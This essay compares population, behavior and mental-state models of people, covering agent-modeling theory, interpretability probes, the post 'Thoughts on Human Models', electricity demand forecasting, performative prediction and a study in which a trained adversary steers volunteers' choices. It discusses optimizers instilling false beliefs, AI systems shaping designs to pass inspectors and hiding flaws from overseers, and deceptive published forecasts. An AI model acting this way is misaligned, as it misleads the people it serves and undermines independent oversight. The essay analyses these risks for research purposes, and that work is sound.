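# Levels of human modeling in predictive systems, from population statistics to theory of mind

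## Three ways to predict people, and the worries about AI that models them

In artificial intelligence, a human model is any part of a system that carries information about how people behave, judge or think. Examples include an electricity company's table of demand by day of the week, the component of a shopping site that predicts a customer's next click, and whatever inside a chatbot allows it to respond sensibly to a user who has misunderstood a question.

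Some AI safety researchers have proposed keeping human models out of the most advanced AI systems. They worry that a system that predicts people well might fool or manipulate them, and that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a being with interests, or a process with goals of its own. These worries seem reasonable for the chatbot but odd for the table of electricity demand. Whether they apply depends on what the model represents about people and on what the rest of the system does with its predictions, two questions that people often confuse. A forecast has no effect until a person or an optimizer acts on it. An optimizer is a component that chooses outputs or actions by their predicted effect on some score.

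### One commuter, three models

Suppose a railway wants to know whether Ana, who holds a season ticket, will board her usual train on Monday. (All the figures are illustrative.)

A population model predicts totals or averages over many people from variables such as date and weather, without representing any individual. The railway's model predicts that 62% of ticket holders travel on Mondays. With 10,000 ticket holders, that means about 6,200 passengers, which the railway can use to decide how many carriages to run. The model can only give Ana the same 62% chance of travelling as every other ticket holder.

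A behavior model is a learned rule that predicts a person's probable next actions from their situation and past actions, without representing beliefs or goals separately. Ana boarded on each of the last three days, and nine in ten people with that record board again, so the model gives her a 90% chance of boarding again.

A mental-state model represents what a person believes, wants or intends and uses that to predict what they will do. Psychologists call the corresponding human ability theory of mind. This morning Ana read an out-of-date notice and now believes that the train is canceled. She still wants to get to work, so she will probably take the bus. The mental-state model bases its prediction on her belief, so it gives her a 5% chance of boarding the train even though the train is running.

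Each of these numbers is a probability given different information, so they do not contradict one another. A mental-state model can also assign probabilities to what Ana might believe. If there is a 60% chance that she read the notice, and she boards 5% of the time when she has read it and 95% of the time when she thinks the train is running, the predicted chance that she boards is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 41%.

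An optimizer could be added to these models and scored on how many people walk past a new coffee stand on the platform. With the population model, it can choose which day to open the stand. If the Friday figure is 48%, opening on Monday instead brings 1,400 more people past the stand without changing anyone's behavior. With the behavior model, it can choose a stimulus. The rule might give Ana 60% on the morning after a missed day, 75% if the railway also texts her a discount, and 70% if it offers her a reserved seat instead. The optimizer would then send the discount, though nothing in the system represents why discounts work.

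With the mental-state model, the system can choose a belief to instill. A true message that the train is running raises the figure for Ana from 5% to 95%. If the score instead rewarded an uncrowded train, the best message for a passenger who correctly expects the train would be the lie that it has been canceled. The model predicts the effects of the correction and the lie equally well, so which one the system sends depends on the score and any rules that constrain its messages.

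The line between stimulus and belief is not always clear. If the railway's records include mistaken cancellation notices, an optimizer with only a behavior model could learn that such notices empty a train, and start sending them. This would mislead passengers even though no part of the system represents them as misled.

The mental-state model mainly adds the ability to predict behavior in situations that the records do not cover. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, contrasts theory of mind with prediction by pattern recognition, which cannot explain the reasoning behind the actions it predicts. Cuzzolin expects theory of mind to help most with rare events, but leaves open how it could do so when it must itself be learned from observation. Cuzzolin also criticizes the field for never having agreed on a formal definition of machine theory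 of mind.

### Subintentional and intentional models

Researchers who build agents that must deal with other agents formalized a similar distinction two decades ago. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates those probabilities as observations arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In an ordinary POMDP, other agents' actions appear only as random disturbance in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first version 2005) adds the other agents to the state, so the agent keeps probabilities over models of its neighbors as well as over physical facts.

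In their notation, a model of another agent $j$ is a triple $m_j = \langle h_j, f_j, O_j \rangle$, where $h_j$ is the history of what $j$ has observed, $f_j$ maps such histories to probabilities over $j$'s actions, and $O_j$ describes how the environment supplies $j$ with observations. Models of this form come in two classes.

Subintentional models are relatively simple functions. The simplest gives every action the same probability. In another, fictitious play, the modeled agent $j$ draws actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which the modeling agent has to estimate. A finite state controller, which moves between internal states as observations come in, can capture more complex habits.

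Intentional models ascribe beliefs, preferences and rationality to $j$. They represent $j$'s beliefs as a probability distribution $b_j$ over the states of the world. They also include $j$'s possible actions, senses and rewards, and predict that $j$ will take the action that is best for $j$ given $b_j$. When $j$ observes something new, an intentional model revises $b_j$, whereas a subintentional model only adds the observation to the history.

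Ana's 90% comes from a subintentional model and her 5% from an intentional one. The population model has no exact counterpart in the framework. The closest is the ordinary POMDP at the bottom level. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes other agents in an ordinary POMDP as "noise". The survey also covers group models, which make joint predictions about several agents, but their predictions still specify who does what. Twenty ticket holders who each either board or stay home have about a million joint outcomes, whereas a population model only has to predict a total between 0 and 20.

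Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi used a toy problem to work out the benefit of the extra structure. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one (a loss of 100) and a prize behind the other (a gain of 10). Each agent can open a door or lose 1 to listen for a growl, which it locates correctly 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is chosen at random again, so each has reason to predict the other's next action. If an agent believes the tiger is behind a particular door with probability $p$, its expected payoff from opening that door is $10(1-p) - 100p$, which exceeds the $-1$ for listening only when $p$ is below 0.1. In a one-round game, an agent whose $p$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 will therefore open each door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8.

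A POMDP that treats the other agent as noise keeps those three probabilities throughout the game. Suppose that in a three-round game the modeling agent listens once and hears a growl on the left and no creaking door. The intentional model now predicts that the other agent will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. These updated predictions raise the modeling agent's expected reward, but only part of the gain comes from tracking the other agent's beliefs, because the intentional model also accounts for how many rounds the other agent has left.

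Nested modeling takes a lot of computation. If agents consider $M$ models at each level and nest them $l$ levels deep ("Ana thinks that the railway thinks..."), solving the problem means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. People do not seem to nest models very deeply either. Albrecht and Stone cite a model fitted to a large body of human play, in which the average depth was about 1.5.

The framework makes an assumption that bears directly on manipulation, which is that an agent's actions can change another agent's beliefs only by changing something the other agent can observe. A notice on a departures board affects Ana's beliefs in this way. Changing beliefs directly would amount to what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "mind control". Because an intentional model already contains the rule by which $j$ revises $b_j$, a planner can use the rule to compute what $j$ will believe after each possible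 notice. The framework also permits rewards that depend on another agent's beliefs, though its designers expected that usually only the physical state would matter. Once someone supplies such a reward, the planner has everything it needs to choose which belief to instill.

### When is a belief really in the model?

In these formal models, a person writes in the beliefs by hand. A system that learns from data has no parts labeled as beliefs, so people can easily talk as if it had beliefs about Ana's beliefs, whether or not it does.

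*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance as a strategy for predicting what a thing will do. Someone using it treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Any system that this strategy predicts well is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

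A system's internal workings do matter to someone who wants to inspect it or remove something from it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses Dennett's example of a programmer who says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful because an opponent can expect to chase that queen around the board, but the program need not contain any statement about queens. Cummins describes several ways this can happen. If a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply, reaching the capacitor step carries the information that the power supply is fine. Directions such as "two lefts, a right" carry the location of a house, but only in combination with the actual streets. A system can also execute a rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. On Cummins's account, a representation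 counts as a belief only if it exists in the system, serves as a premise in its reasoning and can be revised by evidence.

A behavior model may represent beliefs implicitly. Suppose the railway's records include the notices sent to each passenger's phone, and the learned rule gives 5% after a cancellation notice. The mental-state model gives the same figure for a related reason, since people who read such notices generally believe them. But no part of the rule represents what Ana believes. If a colleague tells her that the notice is wrong, the mental-state model can update its representation of her belief, while the rule still gives 5% unless the records also include what colleagues tell passengers.

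Predictions alone often do not show which kind of model produced them. Researchers who study animal minds have argued over this for decades as Povinelli's Problem, which Borg (2018) sets out in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*. A subordinate chimpanzee prefers to go for food that a dominant one did not see being hidden. It may be reasoning about what its rival knows, or only responding to whether an unbroken line ran from the rival's open eyes to the food. Any evidence for a mental state must come from behavior and surroundings, so a rule based on these can always, in principle, give the same prediction. Borg thinks that explanations without mental states fail for humans, because reading behavior works only against a background of attributed mental states. That argument does not automatically apply to software.

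With software, one can at least look inside. A representation is explicit if one can read it out, change it on its own, and see the prediction change as a result. For Ana, this would mean finding the part of the model that encodes "believes the train is canceled", switching it to "believes the train is running" without changing what the model encodes about her job or her love of coffee, and seeing the prediction rise from 5% to about 95%. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses similar criteria. It counts a pattern of activity in a neural network as a representation of a property only if the pattern correlates with the property, the network uses the pattern, and intervening on the pattern can make the network mistake one case for another.

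Researchers usually read a network's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from that activity. A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activity can include leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small made-up example of a network designed so that what the probe detects has no effect on the output.

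*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the problem in a working robot controller. The researchers' probe could tell from the controller's activity how far along the robot was in its task, accounting for 95% of the variance. They then edited the activity so that it indicated 20% more progress at the first layer they probed. Probes on the later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not move toward those of a later stage. This is weaker evidence than a successful edit would have been, because an edit that disappears after one layer may simply have failed, and the researchers tried it on only five demonstrations.

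It is generally hard to edit one thing a network encodes without disturbing others. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested editing methods on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They tried to change the network's encoding of "boy" from singular to plural without disturbing its encoding of "keys", then checked whether the predicted verb changed from "locks" to "lock". Every method involved a tradeoff between fully changing the target and leaving other encodings alone, and none was reliable at every layer. Editing the model's encoding of Ana's belief about the train would be difficult for the same reason. If the edit also disturbed the model's estimate of how late she is running, the prediction could change for the wrong reason.

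Still, some learned representations do pass. Othello-GPT is a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board encoded in its activity, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how editing that encoding changed the moves it predicted. Training a system only to predict behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be only a behavior model, although a board is much simpler to represent than a commuter's mind.

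### The worries in *Thoughts on Human Models*

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, is the fullest case against human models. Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They urged the field to put more effort into designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that work without human models, though they did not regard their arguments as decisive.

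Their first worry is about audits. Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They run it on made-up city data, look over the designs and supporting arguments that come out, and find them convincing. How much should this reassure them? If the system knows about transit and nothing about people's judgments, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people approve of, some of the design's appeal may come from suiting the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, the statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another: a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment that is supposed to check them. An independent audit, a check by a standard that the system was not fitted to, becomes harder to get. (Garrabrant later developed the point into an argument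 about oversight.)

For example, suppose one candidate design in ten is good, and inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the system has shaped its designs to the inspectors' tastes, so that 60% of the bad ones now pass, only one approved design in seven is good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving out the human model does not fully solve the problem, because engineers who reject flawed designs and rework the system until they see no more flaws also select for designs whose flaws they miss. They consider this selection pressure weaker than optimization inside the system, which happens far more often.

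The next worry is bugs. Even with a sound theory of safe AI, the first system that engineers build may differ from the one they intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant would like every nearby design to be safe as well. They describe three ways in which information about people makes the nearby designs worse:

- *Wrongly encoded values.* A system might by mistake pursue some objective without limit. That is bad if the objective concerns abstract puzzles, and probably much worse if it concerns human preferences and has, say, a minus sign in the wrong place.
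- *Manipulation.* A system that ends up doing things people would object to can hide them, or talk people round, more easily if it can infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", the post warns.
- *Threats.* If a system accurately encodes what people value and acts to protect it, outsiders gain something to threaten. Here the system may have the right values and still have inadequate security.

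The other two worries are mind crime and unexpected agents. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A model of a human may come to share whatever properties make humans morally relevant, in which case running, altering or deleting it could wrong someone. Similarly, because humans pursue goals, a system built only to predict them may develop parts that pursue goals. Predicting a reasoner who plans ahead can turn into a search over possible predictors, some of which are themselves reasoners who plan ahead. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely.

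They divide the worries by what each depends on. The audit problem and the bugs depend on information about people, so keeping a system independent of that information would reduce both. Mind crime and unexpected agents depend more heavily on a further claim, that modeling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something that resembles a person.

The post does not rank the kinds of human model. Its definition covers models of stated preferences, observed behavior and approval, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking. Its main example is a predictor of yes-or-no human approval, which doesn't need to model anyone's beliefs. Only the passage on manipulation singles out one kind, "a good psychological model of humans", as especially useful for manipulating people. Elsewhere the post treats human modeling as a yes-or-no choice that designers should probably make early.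 The transit example fits this poorly, because nobody can design a transit system without some estimate of how many people will ride it. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that the task is hard even to specify without modeling humans at all.

One group of worries can also be serious when the other is not. A plain list of the designs a particular inspector has approved contains a lot of information about that inspector but doesn't resemble a person. A lifelike simulation of a medieval villager might resemble a person very closely, but would be almost no help in getting a bad transit plan past a modern engineer.

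## Forecasting electricity demand from the calendar

Grid operators have to keep the supply of electricity equal to demand at every moment, so they forecast demand hour by hour, usually a day ahead. They can do this fairly accurately without information about any single customer, because millions of people get up, cook, work and heat their homes at times that follow the clock, the calendar and the weather.

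### A forecast by hand

The textbook method is a regression that adds up one contribution for each circumstance. It served as a benchmark in the global forecasting competitions of 2012, 2014 and 2017, as *HOPS* (2025) notes. With some interactions left out and a term for holidays added, the equation is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + M_{m(t)} + W_{d(t),h(t)} + p(T_t) + H_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is demand in hour $t$, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\beta_1$ is the slope of a long-term trend. $M$ holds one number for each month, and $W$ holds one for each of the 168 combinations of weekday and hour. $p$ is a curve in the temperature $T_t$, $H_t$ is an adjustment for holidays, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the remaining error. Forecasters choose the coefficients that best fit several years of past demand.

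Suppose a city's utility uses a model with illustrative coefficients to forecast demand at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday in November, when the temperature will be 10°C. The constant is 800 megawatts (MW). The trend adds 0.001 MW for each of the 20,000 hours since the data began, or 20 MW. November adds 30 MW, and the Tuesday 6 p.m. slot adds 260 MW. The temperature curve is $p(T) = -12T + 0.01T^3$, which comes to −110 MW at 10°C. It is lowest at 20°C, when people need neither heating nor cooling. The day is not a holiday, so the forecast is 800 + 20 + 30 + 260 − 110, or 1,000 MW. At 0°C it would be 1,110 MW. At 10°C on a public holiday with an adjustment of −90 MW, it would be 910 MW.

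These coefficients contain a good deal of information about people. The 3 a.m. values are low because most people are asleep, and the weekend values are low because many workplaces close. In a country where most people rest and worship on Fridays, the weekly dip would come on Fridays. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, point out that Good Friday lowers German demand by a similar amount every year, while Labour Day made almost no difference in 2016, when May 1 fell on a Sunday.

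But the coefficients do not show why demand changes, or whose. The −90 MW could mean that every customer uses a little less or that a few large factories have closed. The Good Friday figure would be the same whether people went to church or stayed in bed, if they used the same amount of electricity. If half the city wrongly believed that Tuesday was a holiday, the equation would still give 1,000 MW, since it has no term for beliefs. Ana, the commuter, might use half a kilowatt at that hour, one part in two million of the total, and her habits could not be recovered from the coefficients.

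### How accurate these models are

Zimmermann and Ziel tested a range of models on hourly demand in 24 European countries between 2015 and early 2024. In each of 100 trials they fitted the models to four years of data and forecast the next 52 weeks. Nobody can forecast the weather that far ahead, so they used typical temperatures for the season.

The textbook regression's average errors, added up over the 24 countries, came to 38.5 gigawatts (GW), compared with 20.5 GW for copying the demand from 365 days earlier. The straight-line trend probably contributed, since a slope fitted to four years of data can go far wrong when extended through a pandemic or an energy crisis. A more flexible model, with smooth curves for the hour, week, year and temperature and separate effects for each holiday, reduced the total to 16.1 GW. In Estonia and the Netherlands, its errors were smaller than those of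 the grid operators' own next-day forecasts, although in most countries the operators did much better. Holidays mattered a lot in some places. When Zimmermann and Ziel removed the holiday terms from their full model, the error for Germany rose by 16%.

Temperature improves demand forecasts most where people heat with electricity. In *Towards climate-responsive demand modelling*, Nesbø Gjøsæter, Sorteberg and Scheuerer (2026) started from models that used only the day of the year, which already captured the summer holiday dip in demand. Adding temperature cut the average error by up to 51.5%, with the largest reductions in France and the Nordic countries.

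Forecasters no longer have to specify all these terms by hand. They can use general time-series models, which are neural networks trained in advance on large collections of data from many fields, much as language models are trained on text. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tested several on day-ahead demand in New England, in California and at an anonymous North American utility. The best, Chronos-2, had average errors of 2.6% to 3.2% when they trained it further on each dataset and gave it only past data. When they also gave it exact values for the next day's temperatures and other inputs, the errors fell to between 1.7% and 2.1%. Those lower errors make the model look more accurate than it would be in practice, because no operator knows tomorrow's weather exactly, and the New England inputs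 included the operator's own demand forecast. When they added moderate noise to most of the inputs, the errors were about 2.5%.

The evidence on using such models without further training is more mixed. They did best overall on the 54 energy datasets of *FETS Benchmark* (2026), where Chronos-2 again ranked first. But *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found average errors of 7.7% to over 14% across solar, wind and demand forecasts, and concluded that these errors were far too high for running a grid.

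Chronos-2 has about 120 million parameters, while the regression above has about 200. Chronos-2 is still a population model when a utility uses it this way, because it predicts a total from other totals, dates and temperatures.

### The 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020 the calendar became a poor guide to what people were doing. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured the effect on demand forecasts at EDF, the main French electricity provider. They fitted a model to data from 2012 to August 2019, using the calendar, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. Over the following autumn and winter its average error was 1.39%. In the first month of lockdown that error rose to 4.83%, because the model kept predicting too much demand.

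Demand on every day of the week had come to resemble demand on a Saturday, but treating every day as a Saturday made the forecasts worse, with an error of 6.09%, because the model then predicted too little demand. A Kalman filter, which revises the weight on each term as new observations arrive, worked better. Obst and colleagues set it to allow for a large change at the start of the lockdown, and the error fell to 2.73% in the first month and 1.62% in the following weeks. The Saturday model was still useful in a weighted average of forecasts, where including it reduced the error from 3.01% to 2.54% because its errors were in the opposite direction from those of the other models.

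Italy's lockdown began a week before France's. Adjusting the French model by the changes already visible in Italian demand cut the typical error over the first two days by a third. The advantage faded when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

American operators had similar trouble. Dylan Brewer, writing for the International Association for Energy Economics in 2020, examined the day-ahead forecasts of PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM combined several methods, including three neural networks, but its average error still rose to about 3%, and March 2020 was its fourth-worst month in six years. California ISO's forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high a year later, according to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020). The operator said its models could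 not have anticipated the stay-at-home order (California ISO, 2020).

Chen and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts with mobility data, which Google and Apple had begun publishing from phone locations and requests for directions. The data showed, for example, how far visits to workplaces had fallen in a region. The researchers compared four neural networks on demand in the first half of May 2020. They trained the first only on data from 2018 and 2019, and the second only on data from mid-February to April 2020. They trained the third on those recent weeks plus mobility data, and the fourth on the same kinds of data from several regions at once.

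| Average error | Trained on 2018–2019 | Retrained on recent weeks | With mobility data | With mobility data and shared regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 6.6% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Seattle | 15.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 10.1% | 13.8% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| France | 22.7% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.1% |

Retraining alone made the forecasts worse in seven of the 12 regions studied, probably because the networks had too few days to learn from and behavior was still changing. Networks that used mobility data outperformed the original network in all 12. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) also found mobility data more useful than electricity prices or counts of confirmed cases in every test.

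The repaired models still contained no individuals. Their forecasts improved with mobility figures showing that fewer people were going to work, though nothing in the models represented the virus, the law or anyone's fear of infection.

### When a policy changes what people expect

The lockdowns changed what people could do. A policy can also break a forecast by changing what they expect, an argument now known as the Lucas critique after the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was criticizing the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These had roughly the form

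$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ includes the government's actions, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of coefficients estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed $x_t$ and left $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ summarizes how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If policy follows a new rule $\lambda$ and people know it, the coefficients become $\theta(\lambda)$, and estimates made under the old rule no longer apply.

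One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Earlier economists estimated its effect as if firms believed each change was permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit is typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on raises the amount of machinery firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower that figure somewhat.

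An electricity tariff can cause the same problem. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the city's utility announces that power will cost twice as much between 5 and 8 p.m. from next month. The regression has no price term, so it still forecasts 1,000 MW for Tuesday at 6 p.m. But each of the city's 400,000 households could delay 0.3 kW of its use at that hour, such as a dishwasher or part of a car's charging, which makes 120 MW in all. If households expect the tariff to last, half of them buy timers or change their routines, and 60 MW moves to later in the evening. Demand at 6 p.m. is then 940 MW, so the forecast is 6.4% too high. If the 60 MW moves to 9 p.m., the forecast for that hour is 60 MW too low.

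Adding a price term might not help. Perhaps the utility had doubled the price on a few evenings in earlier years, at a few hours' notice, and demand had fallen by 12 MW because only a tenth of households responded. A regression fitted to those evenings would forecast 988 MW under the new tariff. Its price coefficient would correctly measure the response to a surprise lasting one evening, so it would be wrong for a permanent change, even with the same price, hour and weather.

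To improve its forecast before the tariff starts, the utility needs to know something about why people use power when they do and how long they expect the tariff to last. If a survey finds that half of households expect it to last, and the rest respond as they did to the one-evening increases, demand should fall by 36 MW, to 964 MW. The survey measures beliefs, but only as an average over the city. Lucas's alternative went further and derived the behavior of consumers and firms from their aims and expectations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi would call this an intentional model, although it describes a typical household or firm rather than a particular one.

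A forecaster can often use a simpler model. Lucas wrote that the critique was of "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, since forecasters keep adjusting their coefficients. After a few weeks of the new tariff, refitting would lower the Tuesday 6 p.m. coefficient from 260 to 200 MW, and the error would disappear even if nobody had explained it. The utility needs a richer model mainly when it must choose between tariffs that nobody has tried.

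Data on individual households can help forecast demand. Durham University (2026) describes a project that combined electricity data from 36 British homes with data on the weather and on events such as tariff changes, then used data from 30 of the homes to predict electricity use in the other six. The university says that accuracy improved significantly but gives no figures.

News can also supply facts that the calendar lacks. *Investigation of the Impact of Economic and Social Factors on Energy Demand* (Bai, Camal and Michiorri, 2024) added news topics and economic indicators to forecasts for regions of the UK and Ireland. This lowered the error by 9% in the East Midlands but raised it by about 5% in South Wales. The clearest benefit came on May 8, 2023, a one-off holiday for the coronation of King Charles III, which the calendar software had listed as an ordinary Monday. News text reduced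 the day-ahead forecast error for the East Midlands by 20% that day. Adding the date to the list of holidays would probably have worked at least as well.

### The worries applied to a demand forecast

Most of the worries in *Thoughts on Human Models* hardly apply to the regression. The utility can check a forecast against its meter readings, and the coefficients contain no information about what the utility's engineers find convincing, so a bad forecast cannot be tailored to persuade them.

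Bugs can be expensive, but the damage is limited. If someone inverted the temperature curve, the forecasts would be plainly wrong on the first cold day, and the utility might have to buy emergency power or cut some customers off. But the regression has no goals, so it can't pursue the opposite of what people want or give in to threats against what they value. An attacker could use it to find the evening when a power cut would do most harm, but could do almost as well with a calendar and a thermometer. The utility can't use the model to manipulate people's demand, because its inputs are the date and the weather, which the utility can't change.

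Mind crime and unexpected agents are even less of a concern. Two hundred coefficients do not resemble a person, and adding them up involves no search that could produce a goal-directed process. Chronos-2 is much larger and harder to inspect, but it is unlikely to develop anything like a human mind from predicting load curves.

### Forecasts that change demand

What I have said about audits and manipulation assumes that a forecast leaves demand alone.

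A published forecast may change the outcome it predicts. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for such forecasts. House prices are a common example. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that estimates from the property site Zillow affect what homes sell for.

In performative prediction, the data come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the deployed model, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls $D(\theta)$ the distribution map. Retraining on the new data produces a new model, which shifts the data again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this cycle and points out that a prediction can make itself false as well as true.

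Suppose the utility publishes its 6 p.m. forecast with a request to save power. Without a warning, demand would be 1,000 MW. For every megawatt by which the published forecast $f$ exceeds 940, households cut back by half a megawatt, so demand is

$$1{,}000 - 0.5(f - 940)$$

If the utility publishes a forecast of 1,000 MW, demand is 970 MW. If it publishes 970 MW the next day, under the same conditions, demand is 985 MW. Using each day's demand as the next day's forecast brings the forecast closer to 980 MW, the only forecast that is accurate once published.

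But if the city's grid fails above 975 MW, publishing the accurate forecast of 980 MW leads to a power cut. Publishing 1,000 MW avoids the cut because demand then reaches only 970 MW, even though the forecast is wrong by 30 MW. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions influence the data, and showed that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

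Meter readings no longer check the forecast independently, because the forecast itself affects them. If the utility judged forecasts only by accuracy, it would choose 980 MW. It can also now use the forecast to influence people. If it tells the city to expect 1,000 MW while privately expecting 970 MW, it deceives its customers. It can do this with a single number for their average response, without modeling anyone's mind. It could avoid the deception by saying that demand will reach 1,000 MW unless people cut back.

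Prices can have the same effect without any false statement. Once the utility has estimated how much demand falls when the price rises, an optimizer can choose the price that brings demand to a target. *Performative Prediction* (2023) observes that when predictions have consequences, a firm can use the predictor to intervene for its own ends.

A forecast of electricity demand does not always change demand, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* goes too far when it says that performativity occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. If an operator keeps a forecast private and uses it only to decide which power plants to start, customers have no reason to change what they do unless that decision alters the prices they pay. Even a published forecast or a citywide price reaches everyone in the same form. With only a population model, the utility could raise the evening price for the whole city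 but could not identify which customers would respond to a discount instead.

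## Steering people's choices with a model of their habits

An optimizer that had only a behavior model of Ana could still pick the offer most likely to get her back on the train. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a laboratory version of such a system and tried it on 660 people. They fitted a small neural network to records of people's choices, trained a second network to steer the first, then used the second to steer new volunteers.

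### How the system works

In the simplest of the three tasks, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, the software sets which squares will pay, but the person sees the result only for the square they pick. The software must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the 100 rounds. The goal is to get the person to pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

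Dezfouli and colleagues began with records of 484 people who had played the game when nobody was trying to steer them with a trained network. To these they fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a short list of numbers as a running summary of the past. If $x_t$ is the summary in round $t$, $a_{t-1}$ the person's last choice and $r_{t-1}$ the reward it brought, the network computes

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_t)$$

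The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so $\pi_t(a)$ is the predicted probability that the person will choose $a$ in round $t$. Training adjusts $f$ and $W$ to minimize the sum of $-\log \pi_t(a_t)$ over all people and rounds, where $a_t$ is the choice the person made. A round adds 0.22 to the sum if the network gave that choice a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it gave 20%. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a summary of ten numbers worked best for this task, and summaries of eight and three numbers worked best for the other two.

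They then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, against it. In each round, the adversary receives the first network's summary and predictions, the round number, and the number of rewards it has already placed on each square. It decides whether to put a reward on the target, the other square, both or neither, and scores a point whenever the simulated player picks the target. They used a simulated player because training ran for up to 900,000 steps, far more than human volunteers could have supplied.

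When a real person plays, the first network uses that person's choices instead of its own to update the summary it passes to the adversary. The 157 people who played against the adversary picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. Simulated players had picked it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new volunteers may have differed from the people in the original records. The adversary may also have pushed the first network into situations that were rare in those records, where its predictions were poor.

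The adversary's main advantage is that people never see the rewards they miss. Suppose the first network predicts a 90% chance that someone will pick the target next. A reward placed on the other square in that round will go unnoticed nine times in ten. If the adversary could place all 50 rewards, 25 on each square, in rounds like this, the person would find on average 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's.

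In simulated games, the adversary typically began by putting rewards on the target square several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later without changing the player's choices much. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these attempts, when the player was about to return to the target.

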